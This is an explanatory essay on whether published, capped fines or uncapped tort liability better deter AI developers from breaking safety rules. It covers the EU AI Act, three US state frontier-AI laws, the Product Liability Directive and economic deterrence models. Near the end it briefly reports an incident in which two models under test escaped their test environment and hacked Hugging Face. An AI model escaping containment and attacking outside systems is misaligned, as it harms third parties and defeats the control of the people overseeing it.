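# Predictable Fines and Open-Ended Liability as Deterrents for AI Developers

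## The fines and liabilities that AI developers face

Public authorities can fine companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) for breaking a rule, and people harmed by those companies can sue them for compensation. The European Union and the American states of California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that cover the most capable AI models, and all of these laws rely on fines with published maximums. Some critics think a developer that knows the most a breach can cost will simply pay the fine, and would rather have courts make developers pay for all the harm they cause, with no upper limit. Others would give regulators wide freedom to decide whom to pursue and how hard. Defenders of published fines reply that companies obey best when they know the penalty in advance.

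### The instruments

A fixed fine is a sum written into the law, such as $1,000 for every day that a company fails to file a form. A turnover-based fine is a percentage of the company's turnover, its total sales in a year before costs. It grows with the company's sales, and a company has to pay it even if it makes no profit. Either kind can set the legal maximum, or cap, and laws often combine them. A cap of "€15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher" keeps the maximum for a small company at €15 million and lets it rise with turnover for a large one.

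A cap on fines gives a company less information than a fine schedule does. Parking authorities usually publish a schedule that sets the fine for each kind of breach, or limits it to a narrow range, so a driver can look up what a violation would cost. When a court can impose any fine from nothing to $1 million, depending on how serious it finds the breach, the company knows only the maximum.

Tort liability is the duty to pay court-ordered compensation to people one has harmed. Compensatory damages cover the victim's losses, including medical bills, lost earnings and, in most legal systems, some amount for pain. Courts, mainly in the United States, may award punitive damages on top of this to punish or deter.

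The rule of liability matters as much as the amount. Under negligence, a defendant pays only if it took less than reasonable care, so a trial about an AI model would depend on what tests and safeguards a sensible developer would have used. Strict liability makes the defendant pay for the harm it caused, however careful it was. If a developer tested a model thoroughly and the model still contributed to someone's death, the developer would probably win under negligence and lose under strict liability.

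In discretionary enforcement, an authority has wide latitude to choose whom to pursue, which remedy to use and how much to fine. Almost every regulator has some discretion, but some have more than others.

### Four laws and their maximum fines

The EU's AI Act has separate penalty rules for general-purpose models and for systems. A general-purpose model is a trained program that can do many kinds of task. A system is a product built on a model, such as a chatbot or a tool for screening job applicants. Under *Article 101*, the European Commission, the EU's executive, may fine a provider of general-purpose models if it finds that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

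Article 99 of the EU AI Act sets three tiers of fines for breaches involving AI systems. The highest tier applies to practices the Act bans, such as certain kinds of manipulation, and carries a maximum of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter XII*). Most other breaches carry fines of up to €15 million or 3%, and giving the authorities false information carries up to €7.5 million or 1%.

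In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which kept the figures in Article 101 but changed who enforces Article 99. National authorities were originally responsible for most of that enforcement. The AI Office, a body within the Commission, now has sole charge of systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions for some regulated products and public uses. It also has sole charge of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines (Council of the EU, 2026). For a company such as OpenAI, which makes both the model and the chatbot, one body therefore enforces most of the Act's penalties. The Omnibus also softened the rule for "small mid-caps", companies just above the size of a small business. Their maximum fine for all violations except banned practices is now the lower of the two figures.

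All three American laws put most of their duties on a "large frontier developer", a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a developer must publish and follow a safety framework, a document explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also report serious incidents to the state. California's SB 53, the first of the three laws, allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same maximum for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois copied New York's figures in its SB 315 and added a yearly audit by an independent third party (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

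| Law | Maximum fine | Who enforces it | Can private people sue under it? | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 (general-purpose models) | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission, through the AI Office | No | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 99 (AI systems) | Banned practices: 7% or €35 million. Most other breaches: 3% or €15 million. False information: 1% or €7.5 million. Usually the higher figure; the lower for some smaller companies | National authorities; the AI Office for systems built on a developer's own model and for AI in the largest platforms | No, but they can complain to the authority | Bans apply now; main duties for high-risk systems from December 2027 and August 2028 |
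| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | State Attorney General | No, except whistleblowers | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement | State Attorney General; an office of the Department of Financial Services for the daily penalty | No | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement | State Attorney General; the state's emergency management agency for the daily penalty | No | From 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |

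California's exception for whistleblowers is narrow. Employees can sue a developer that violates their whistleblower rights, and the developer may have to pay their legal fees, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Members of the public who think a developer has ignored its own safety framework must rely on the Attorney General to act.

The maximum fine is much larger in Europe than in the American states. If euros and dollars are treated as equal, the Commission could fine a developer with annual sales of 20 billion up to 600 million under Article 101. A first violation in any of the three states would cost the same developer at most 1 million, or 0.005% of its sales. Even for the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Before the amendment, New York's maximums were $10 million and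 $30 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the legislature cut both by 90%.

The turnover percentages also amount to a little less for a fast-growing company, because the authority has to apply them to the previous year's turnover. If a developer's turnover doubles every year, 3% of last year's turnover is 1.5% of this year's.

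### Ceilings and tariffs

Almost every figure in the table is a maximum, and the laws leave the actual amount open. The only fixed rate is the $1,000 a day that New York and Illinois charge for failing to file a disclosure statement, which is trivial for companies of this size.

In all three states the penalty varies with the severity of the violation, but the statutes give no scale for measuring severity, so the amount depends on judgement. The number of violations may matter more. Ten violations in New York could cost $28 million (one at $1 million and nine at $3 million), and ten in California $10 million. But the clause in Public.Law limits only the fine for each violation, to $1 million, and does not define how to count violations. A developer that submits ten late reports about one faulty model therefore cannot be sure whether it has committed one violation or ten.

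Article 101 requires the Commission to weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, to keep the fine proportionate, and to take into account commitments the provider has made, including those in voluntary codes of practice. The Commission "may" impose a fine, so it can also decide not to. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, lower or raise any fine it imposes. A provider can therefore calculate its maximum fine from last year's accounts, but the likely fine depends on officials and judges who have almost no record in this field yet.

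Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm that advises technology companies, reports that the AI Office has described "technical compliance dialogues", or discussions with a company about how it meets the rules, as its preferred first step. The firm adds that it is hard to predict how the office will use its formal powers. For AI systems, the Omnibus also allows a developer under investigation to offer commitments. If the AI Office accepts them, it can make them binding and close the case without a fine.

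A company can lose more than the maximum fine. In serious cases the AI Office can have a provider restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, and the lost sales could easily exceed 3% of turnover. In cases about AI systems, the office can also charge a company the whole cost of supervising it and enforcing the rules against it. If the company still refuses to comply, the office can add periodic penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day until it does. A company that held out for a year would owe up to 5% of a year's turnover on top of the original fine, and the Council of the EU text does not limit the number of days.

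American developers face similar uncertainty from older laws. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* says the request may be a sign of scrutiny under consumer-protection, privacy or computer-crime laws. The maximum fines in the new state laws do not apply to claims under these older laws.

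These laws make the maximum fine predictable but not the actual amount, so the common description of them as predictable fines is only partly accurate. The AI Act in particular gives its enforcers considerable discretion below the cap. The three approaches that critics and defenders argue over are harder to distinguish in the statutes than in theory.

### Liability without a cap

None of the new American laws replaces tort. The RAISE Act creates no right for private people to sue over breaches of its own rules, but its duties come on top of those in other law and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, in the version that the state Senate passed, has the same clause. Someone whom an AI model injures can therefore still sue the developer under ordinary state tort law, which has no general ceiling on compensation. (Many states do limit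 particular items, such as punitive damages or payments for pain and suffering, and the US Supreme Court has held that grossly excessive punitive awards violate the Constitution.)

OpenAI already faces a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to wrongful death, mental distress and a "dangerous public nuisance", Axios reports. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely under current law to hold AI makers strictly liable, at least if judges see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to show that the company was negligent in how it tested, released, monitored or safeguarded the model. That is harder while there is no settled standard of reasonable care in AI development. Calo still expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

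Plaintiffs may not need to explain what happened inside a model, though. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from the event without examining the underlying data. That reasoning seems to work best where the failure is obvious, and less well where a chatbot gave poor advice over many weeks to someone who was already unwell.

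The EU has gone further towards strict liability. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the revised Product Liability Directive, applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that did not mention software. The new definition of a product includes software, and DataGuidance's bulletin *EU* (2024) cites a recital that treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

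Under the directive, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person may expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider, among other things, its ability to keep learning after release. This is narrower than pure strict liability, since a product can cause harm without being defective. The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when it should. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant can also obtain a presumption of a defect or a causal link by showing that it is likely. The defendant may then try to rebut the presumption.

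Article 15 of the directive also bars contracts and national laws from limiting what a manufacturer owes an injured person. The old directive let member states cap this liability, and Germany set its cap at €85 million for personal injury. Freshfields' *Product risks today* notes that the German bill implementing the new directive removes this cap and a rule that made victims bear the first €500 of any property damage. Parliament was still considering the bill in June 2026, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act* (2026).

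Liability under the directive is uncapped, but only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. The directive excludes property and data that people use for professional purposes. If an AI agent wiped a hospital's servers, the hospital could not claim for its lost records under the directive and would have to rely on other national law. A patient injured as a result could still claim if the agent was defective and the defect caused the injury.

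Manufacturers also keep a "development risk" defence, which protects them from liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This could matter a lot for AI, where developers often cannot predict what a new model will do. But the defence is somewhat limited for them because the test covers knowledge at launch and for as long as the product remains within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer that can still send out updates has that control. A&O Shearman's *Update on product liability law* concludes that the defence may be unavailable to makers of AI systems that keep learning under their control. Member states can also remove the defence for particular kinds of product if they can justify this in the public interest.

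Older products stay under the 1985 rules, including any national cap. If a model went on sale in November 2026 and injured someone in 2028, the old directive would still govern the claim. Since developers update their models often, courts may have to decide when an updated model counts as a new product.

### Breach and harm

Every fine in the table is for breaking a rule, whether or not anybody gets hurt. In California, a large developer that never publishes its safety framework owes a penalty even if its models work perfectly. In the EU, a developer can be fined for refusing to let the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model. The state laws mention deaths and injuries mostly to define what a developer must report. If a developer in New York loses control of a model and somebody dies, it must report this within 72 hours of establishing that it happened. If it does so, has followed its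 framework and has told the truth about its risks, it owes no penalty under the RAISE Act for the death itself.

Tort law normally requires an injured claimant, so a developer that releases a dangerous model owes no damages if the model happens to harm no one, however reckless the release was. But a developer that has obeyed every regulation can still owe damages if a court finds that its model was defective or that reasonable care required more. The difference between fines and damages is especially important for catastrophic risks, which the state laws define as risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A developer can be fined for skipping a safety assessment even if no such incident has happened. A damages claim comes only after the incident, when the developer may not have the money to pay it.

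Fines that the AI Office collects under its new powers go into the EU's general budget, while damages go to the people who were hurt. Victims therefore have a reason to bring cases that a busy regulator might not pursue, but only once they have suffered a loss and can trace it to the developer.

EU law connects the two systems at one point. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product was defective if the claimant shows that it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage they suffered. A developer that breaches the AI Act's safety rules could therefore face a capped fine as well as lawsuits that are easier for victims to win, with no cap on what they can recover.

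## How economists calculate a penalty that deters

Whether a fine deters a company from breaking a rule depends on the size of the fine, what the company would gain from the breach, and how likely it is to get caught. The usual way of combining these comes from the economist Gary Becker, whose article *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) treated lawbreaking as an ordinary choice. In his account, people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and money on something else. Differences in costs and benefits, rather than a special criminal motive, explain why some people offend and others don't.

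### When a breach pays

Suppose a company gains an amount G by breaking a rule. The authority catches it with probability p and imposes a fine F. If the company escapes, it keeps G. If the authority catches it, it keeps G but pays F. Its average result is therefore:

(1 − p) × G + p × (G − F) = G − p × F

The last term, p × F, is the expected penalty. A company that cares only about its average result will obey the rule if p × F > G, which is the same as F > G/p. If it has one chance in five of getting caught, the fine has to be more than five times the gain.

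Suppose a hypothetical developer with a turnover of $20 billion a year can gain $1 billion by skipping a legally required safety test, perhaps by getting its model to market before a rival. The authority has a 50% chance of finding out. Under a cap of 3% of turnover, the EU's figure for general-purpose models, the fine can't be more than $600 million. The expected penalty is therefore $300 million, and skipping the test leaves the developer $700 million better off on average. The fine would have to exceed $2 billion, or 10% of turnover, to deter the developer.

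More inspections would not solve this, because even a developer certain to be caught would pay $600 million and keep $400 million. Becker showed that an authority can usually get the same expected penalty from a small fine and many inspections as from a large fine and few. He favoured large fines and few inspections for offenders who care only about averages, because inspectors cost money while a fine only transfers it. A cap limits how far an authority can raise fines in place of inspections, and if the cap is below the developer's gain, no amount of spending on detection can make up the difference.

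With a 50% chance of detection, a 3% cap deters only breaches worth less than 1.5% of turnover, and this breach is worth 5%. The cap would deter it only if the developer's turnover were above $66.7 billion and the gain stayed at $1 billion. A company three times as large might well gain more from launching early.

The American state laws fall much further short of a penalty that deters. A $1 million fine covers 0.1% of the gain even if detection is certain. California's Attorney General would have to find more than 1,000 separate violations to make the breach unprofitable, or more than 2,000 if the chance of detection were 50%. Counting ten late reports as ten violations instead of one would still leave the total fine far below the gain.

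### Making the offender bear the harm

A fine above G/p makes a breach unprofitable. Becker, however, wanted to minimise society's total losses, including the cost of catching and punishing offenders, which can mean tolerating offences whose benefits exceed the harm.

Polinsky and Shavell's dictionary entry *law, public enforcement of* (2008) sets the fine for a breach at H/p, where H is the harm to others and p is the probability that the company is caught and fined. The expected penalty is then p × (H/p), or H, so the company bears the whole harm on average and breaks the rule only if it gains more than everyone else loses. *The optimal level of fines* (2011), an article by the economics consultancy Oxera, gives an example. If an offence costs society €1,000 and the authorities catch one offender in five, the fine should be €5,000, because the one who pays then covers the harm done by all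 five.

In *Optimal Sanctions for Antitrust Violations* (1983), the economist William Landes applied the idea to cartels, groups of firms that agree to keep prices high. He imagined a cartel that overcharges its customers by $100 in total and causes a "deadweight loss" of $50, the value lost when customers buy less because of the higher price. Suppose first that the authority always catches the cartel. A $50 fine would match the net loss to society, since the $100 only moves from customers to the cartel, but the firms would pay it and keep the other $50. A $10,000 fine would stop them, but it would also stop a cartel that saved $51 in production costs by restricting output, even though that cartel would do society $1 more good than harm.

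Landes would charge the firms for all the harm they do to others, $150, so that they form a cartel only if they would gain more than that. If the authority wins only one case in three and each case costs $10 to enforce, the fine rises to $160 divided by one third, or $480.

Now suppose that skipping the safety test causes $5 billion of harm. The harm-based fine at p = 0.5 is $10 billion. Under ordinary tort liability, if victims have a 50% chance of winning full compensation, the developer expects to pay $2.5 billion. This is only half the harm, but it is more than the developer gains by skipping the test, so it runs the test.

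| Penalty for skipping the test | Amount if the developer has to pay | Expected cost at p = 0.5 | Does it deter a $1 billion gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-law maximum for one violation | $1 million | $0.5 million | No |
| Cap of 3% of turnover | $600 million | $300 million | No |
| Fine just above G/p | Just over $2 billion | Just over $1 billion | Yes |
| Full compensation for the harm | $5 billion | $2.5 billion | Yes |
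| Fine of H/p | $10 billion | $5 billion | Yes |

Compensation still leaves the developer bearing only half the harm on average. If skipping the test were worth $3 billion, the developer would skip it, and others would lose $2 billion more than the developer gained. Another $5 billion in punitive damages would make the developer bear all of the harm on average.

The example also favors liability because it assumes victims are as likely to prove their case in court as the regulator is to discover a missing test, at 50% each. The regulator's task may be easier, since it may only need to ask for the paperwork. If the victims' chance were 20%, the developer would expect to pay $1 billion, exactly what it gains.

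The $5 billion figure also applies to harm that is certain, but skipping a test usually only raises the chance of an accident. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a company that stores chemicals in a substandard tank. The state can fine the company for using the tank, or make it pay only if the tank ruptures. Both penalties can deter equally well in principle, but the fine for using the tank can be much smaller because it only has to reflect the average harm. Suppose skipping the test creates a 10% chance of a $50 billion disaster. The average harm is again $5 billion, so a $10 billion fine for skipping the test would be enough at p = 0.5. A penalty that applied only after a disaster would have to be $100 billion, which is probably far more than a company of this size could pay. However, the harm is easier to measure after an accident. Before one, somebody has to estimate both the probability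 and the size of the disaster, and there is no good record to base those estimates on.

### Choosing between gain and harm

In the example, the gain-based fine and the harm-based fine both lead the developer to run the test. Their effects differ when the harm is smaller than the gain. If skipping the test did only $400 million of harm, the harm-based fine, H/p, would be $800 million, with an expected cost of $400 million. The developer would skip the test, and on Becker's reasoning it should. The gain-based fine, which is above $2 billion, would still make it run the test.

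The harm-based rule suits conduct that is sometimes worth the damage. In Oxera's example, one driver's speeding costs society €15 and half of speeders get caught, so the fine is €30. Some well-off drivers are still willing to pay it, which is a good result under the theory. The fine then works as a price, which many people find objectionable for serious offences.

The gain-based rule suits conduct that nobody can justify. Becker himself accepted that if all offences did more harm than good and enforcement cost nothing, fines should be high enough to eliminate them. Bageri, Katsoulacos and Spagnolo (2013), in *The Distortive Effects of Antitrust Fines Based on Revenue*, include cartels in this group unless they make production more efficient. The American legal scholars Ginsburg and Wright (2012), in *Antitrust Sanctions*, argue that the total sanction for price-fixing should be just large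 enough to remove the profit.

Some breaches of AI law resemble price-fixing more than speeding. Lying to a regulator about a model's dangers is hard to defend on any grounds. The case against skipping a test is less clear, because some tests will turn out to be useless and some delays will keep good products from people who need them. But a developer's $1 billion gain may overstate the benefit to society. If most of that gain comes from customers who would otherwise have bought from a rival that did run the test, the rival's losses belong in H, as the overcharge does in Landes's cartel example.

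The two rules also need different information. Bageri and colleagues note that a cartel's profits are a bit easier to estimate than its customers' losses, which favours fines based on gain. But a gain-based fine leaves little room for error. If the authority in the example underestimates the gain by 10%, it sets the fine at about $1.8 billion, and the breach is profitable because the expected penalty is only $900 million. If it underestimates the harm by 10%, it sets the fine at $9 billion, and the expected penalty is still $4.5 billion. A rough estimate of the harm is therefore enough to deter when the harm is much larger than the gain.

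### Turnover as a substitute

Turnover is easier to look up than gain or harm, but it can be a poor guide to both. Bageri and colleagues point out that a cap based on total turnover allows much larger fines for a company that sells many things than for one that sells only the product in question. Suppose a second developer gains the same $1 billion by skipping the same test, with the same danger to the public, but belongs to a group with $400 billion in sales, mostly from advertising and shopping. Its cap is $12 billion and its maximum expected fine is $6 billion, so a fine within the cap can deter it. The specialist, with its cap of $600 million, still skips the test.

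Becker argued that a fine shouldn't depend on the offender's wealth, since the harm doesn't depend on who causes it. He quotes the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who disagreed and thought a fine should always be a fixed share of the offender's fortune, because the same sum hurts a poor man more than a rich one. Becker seems right about companies, because a billion dollars of extra profit is worth about the same to shareholders whether the company is large or small.

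Legislators mostly set caps to avoid bankrupting the companies they fine. Bageri and colleagues would prefer no cap, but if there must be one, they would tie it to the profit from the breach or the loss it caused, as American cartel law does. Under that law, the maximum fine for a company is $100 million, twice the gain or twice the loss, whichever is greatest. For the invented developer, twice the gain would be $2 billion. With a 50% chance of detection, the expected fine would be $1 billion, equal to the profit.

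An authority whose maximum fine is too low to deter an offence can still reduce the harm by fining worse versions of the offence more heavily. Houba, Motchenkova and Wen (2011), in *Antitrust Enforcement and Marginal Deterrence*, showed this for a cartel that the maximum fine can't deter. The best schedule of fines makes a small overcharge more attractive to the cartel than a large one, so the cartel does less damage.

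The developer might face a similar choice if it could run a shortened test, which is also illegal, and gain $750 million instead of $1 billion. If both breaches carry the full $600 million fine, the developer skips the test, because that earns it $700 million on average after fines, compared with $450 million for the shortened test. If the regulator reduces the fine for the shortened test to below $100 million, the developer does better by running it. A regulator that always imposes the maximum fine can't steer the developer toward the shortened test in this way.

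### Three kinds of uncertainty

People who argue about whether penalties should be predictable often have different uncertainties in mind. A developer may not know whether the authority will catch it, what the rule requires, or how much it will have to pay. With a parking fine, only the chance of getting caught is uncertain. A strict duty to run a named test, with full compensation for any harm, would make the rule clear but leave the amount uncertain. A duty to take "reasonable care", with a fixed fine of $1 million, would set the amount but leave the developer unsure what the rule requires.

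The basic model already includes p, the chance of getting caught, but deterrence depends on what the company believes p to be. Polinsky and Shavell note that if an authority hires more inspectors and companies take years to notice, the extra inspectors deter nobody in the meantime. Oxera adds that people forget past fines and underestimate their chances of getting caught, and that both biases weaken deterrence. Boyer, Faye and Kotchoni (2017) warn in *Challenges and Pitfalls in Cartel Policy and Fining* that a cartel's harm and its probability of detection are both hard to measure, so a regulator can't calculate H/p with much confidence.

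Uncertainty about what the rule requires leads to mistakes, and mistakes reduce deterrence in two ways. Suppose the authority investigates the developer with probability p whether or not it has broken the rule. It wrongly clears a guilty company with probability a and wrongly fines an innocent one with probability b. A guilty developer expects to pay p × (1 − a) × F and an innocent one p × b × F. Only the difference gives it a reason to obey, so the condition for deterrence becomes:

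(1 − a − b) × p × F > G

With a fine of $2.4 billion and p = 0.5, the expected penalty without mistakes is $1.2 billion, and the developer runs the test. If a and b are both 10%, the difference in expected penalty between skipping the test and running it falls to $960 million, and skipping it becomes profitable.

Vague rules can also make companies too careful. Polinsky and Shavell note that where liability depends on fault, companies often take excessive precautions to avoid being wrongly found at fault. A developer might run five tests where two would do, or drop a useful product. Bageri and colleagues cite a model in which companies don't know whether an authority will judge their conduct harmful. In some cases in that model, the best fine is zero. They doubt this result applies to cartels, where everyone knows the rule. It seems more relevant to AI, where nobody has settled what counts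 as adequate testing.

In the basic model, uncertainty about the size of a fine does not by itself change deterrence. A company that cares only about averages treats a certain fine of $2.2 billion the same as an even chance of $400 million or $4 billion. It would behave differently only if secrecy made it expect a higher average, or if it disliked risk. When fines are capped, though, an unpredictable amount can only lower the average below the cap. If fines are spread evenly between nothing and a cap of $600 million, they average $300 million, and the expected penalty at p = 0.5 is $150 million, compared with $300 million if every fine were set at the cap. The AI Act sets only a maximum, so a calculation that uses the full 3% overstates the expected penalty.

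### What the result assumes

The basic condition assumes the company is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares about the average result and not about how widely the results vary. Bageri and colleagues consider this assumption natural for firms and their managers. A risk-averse company would be easier to deter. It might refuse an even chance of gaining $1 billion or losing $800 million, which a risk-neutral company would accept. But the 3% cap in the example wouldn't deter even a risk-averse developer, which would make $1 billion if it escaped the fine and still make $400 million if it didn't. A company close to failure may instead seek risk and launch early even when the average result is a loss.

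The model treats the company as one person, but managers' incentives can differ from the company's. An executive who skips the test, earns a $20 million bonus for an early launch and leaves before the investigation starts gains from the breach even if shareholders lose billions. Polinsky and Shavell argue that a company facing the right fine has good reason to monitor its employees and write contracts that discourage this. But the company can only take money from them, and few employees could repay even a small part of a large fine. That is one economic argument for prison terms, and Ginsburg and Wright think ever larger corporate fines are misguided partly because sanctions should also reach the individuals responsible. Conversely, a safety manager whose career would end with a scandal may insist on the test even when breaking the rule would be profitable for the company.

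The developer may also lose more than the fine. Boyer and colleagues list damage to its reputation, a fall in its share price and private lawsuits. If getting caught costs the developer an extra R, the condition becomes p × (F + R) > G. With a fine of $600 million, R would have to exceed $1.4 billion, or 7% of a year's turnover. That could happen if business customers stopped trusting the developer's models. It seems less likely if the breach was a missing document that customers never cared about. With a $1 million fine, nearly all the deterrence would have to come from R.

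Regulators have other remedies, such as taking a model off the market. If the model brings in $10 billion a year and the developer's costs continue while it is unavailable, about seven weeks off the market would make up the missing $1.4 billion. Confiscating the gain would not be enough to deter the developer, even combined with the fine. Suppose a developer that is caught loses the whole $1 billion gain and also pays the $600 million fine. It still has an even chance of keeping $1 billion or losing $600 million, so it comes out $200 million ahead on average.

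Lawsuits that follow a fine could make a larger difference. In an example from Oxera, victims win damages in three quarters of the cases where the authority catches the offender, so the fine can be lower without weakening deterrence. In the developer's case, p × F is still $300 million, so expected damages must exceed $700 million to deter the breach. If the harm is $5 billion and the authority has a 50% chance of exposing the breach, victims would then need a more than 28% chance of recovering in full. A capped fine that doesn't deter the breach by itself could therefore do so if the investigation behind it gave victims the evidence they needed to sue.

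## The case for published, capped fines

A $1 million fine can't deter a breach worth $1 billion, by the arithmetic above. Supporters of published, capped fines can accept this, but they argue that a penalty also has to be fair, and cheap enough to enforce that an authority can use it often. A company may then change its behaviour more in response to a modest fine it expects to pay than to a much larger one it expects to avoid.

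### Notice and equal treatment

Supporters of published, capped fines argue that a company should be able to find out what the law forbids, and what a breach could cost, before it acts. The US Supreme Court applied this principle to punitive damages in *BMW v. Gore* (1996), when it overturned a $2 million award against a carmaker that had sold a repainted car as new. The Court held that fairness requires notice of both the conduct that may be punished and how severe the penalty may be. Unlike an open-ended award, a published maximum tells a company in advance the most it could have to pay.

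Knowing the rule in advance probably matters more to AI developers than knowing the size of the fine, because nobody has settled what adequate testing is. The state laws avoid this problem by requiring each large developer to write its own safety framework and fining it for not following that framework. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A developer has little ground to claim it didn't know a rule it wrote, but it can also write an undemanding one.

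A published schedule of fines also makes it harder for officials to treat similar companies differently. If two developers each file an incident report a week late, both owe the same amount, even if one supplies the government and the other is out of favor with the governor. Present laws mostly set only a maximum, so in New York one of those developers could pay $1 million and the other nothing.

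### Fines before anyone is hurt

A developer can be fined for breaking a rule before anyone is injured, whereas damages require an injury. In *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for lawmakers from the Institute for Law & AI, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) point out that remedies after the event may come too late when harm spreads quickly. They add that victims suffer the harm first and then have to seek compensation through a slow and expensive process. People who can't afford a lawyer, or whose individual losses are too small to justify a lawsuit, may get nothing.

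New York's RAISE Act originally went further in this direction. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 banned developers from releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The Attorney General could have fined a developer for releasing such a model before any harm occurred. The amended Act dropped the ban. It penalises a large developer for failing to publish or file a required document, making false statements about risk, failing to report an incident, or not following its own framework.

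Most of these failures are easier to prove than an unreasonable risk, so they are more likely to lead to a fine. But a developer that publishes a weak framework and follows it can release a dangerous model without owing a fine.

### Likelihood and size

The main evidence that a penalty's likelihood matters more than its size comes from criminology. Daniel Nagin of Carnegie Mellon University reviewed the research in 2013 and restated his findings in a later essay, *Deterrence*. The idea that certain punishment deters better than harsh punishment goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher Cesare Beccaria. Nagin narrowed it and argues that the certainty of getting caught deters more than the severity of the punishment.

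Nagin relies on five studies of imprisonment that he considers convincing. One was a randomised trial that found the threat of even a short time in jail was a powerful incentive to pay overdue court fines. Another looked at California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious conviction could bring 25 years or more. People with two strikes were arrested about 20% less often than similar people with one.

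The other three studies found no effect on crime. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect on those crimes. Young people in Florida committed about as much crime just after turning 18, when they became subject to harsher adult courts, as just before. In a national survey, young men who reached the age of adult prosecution put their chance of going to jail for stealing a car 5.2 percentage points higher on average, but there was no convincing sign that they committed fewer crimes.

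Nagin concludes that making an already long sentence longer deters little or not at all. He attributes this partly to the fact that people can lose their job and their family's respect when they are arrested, whatever sentence follows. Tyler (2024), in another review of deterrence research, ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last. Speed matters particularly for fines because a company gains by paying late. At 10% interest, a fine paid five years after the breach costs the developer about 62% of the stated amount.

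Curl and Rozenshtein apply Nagin's finding to AI. They suggest that governments may gain more by investing in monitoring than by raising maximum penalties, and that well-publicised cases may matter mostly because they make other companies expect to get caught. A concentrated industry is also easier to monitor. Only a handful of models currently exceed the computing threshold in the state laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), though analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. But Curl and Rozenshtein don't recommend low fines, warning that a company may treat a small fine as a cost of doing business.

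None of Nagin's five studies is about companies. A teenager who steals a car may not know the sentence, but a developer employs lawyers to read the penalty clause. The developer may therefore care as much about the size of the fine as about the chance of paying it, as in Becker's model.

The studies of longer sentences also started from penalties that were already severe, whereas a $1 million fine is very small for a company with $20 billion in sales. Nagin thinks that lengthening short sentences does deter crime, and that a penalty has to be "sufficiently costly" to work. His review is a good argument for better monitoring, but not for keeping fines low, and it may even support raising them.

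A low cap could make enforcement less likely. In all three states, the Attorney General has to bring a civil action to collect anything beyond the small daily penalties, and a lawsuit against a well-funded developer could cost a good part of the $1 million it might win. Supporters of low fines could answer that these fines are more likely to be imposed, because officials hesitate less to impose them and companies have less reason to fight them. That is plausible for parking tickets, but less so for fines that require a lawsuit.

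The regulator also has to be able to detect the breach. Curl and Rozenshtein note that an authority can easily check whether a developer has submitted a model for review, but needs whistleblowers, audits or investigations to learn whether its internal practices match its public promises. And no fine is possible for an event the rules don't cover. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the incident fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules, and the public learned of it because OpenAI chose to reveal it.

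### Mistakes and planning

A cap also limits the damage when an authority fines a company that has done nothing wrong. Suppose it investigates half of all developers and wrongly fines one in ten of the innocent ones it investigates. An innocent developer's expected loss is then $50,000 with a $1 million fine, $30 million with the $600 million fine from the earlier example, and $500 million with the $10 billion harm-based fine. A developer facing an expected loss of $500 million might abandon a useful product that broke no rule. Mistakes are especially likely while regulators are still learning what good testing looks like, so this is a better argument for low caps now than for permanent ones.

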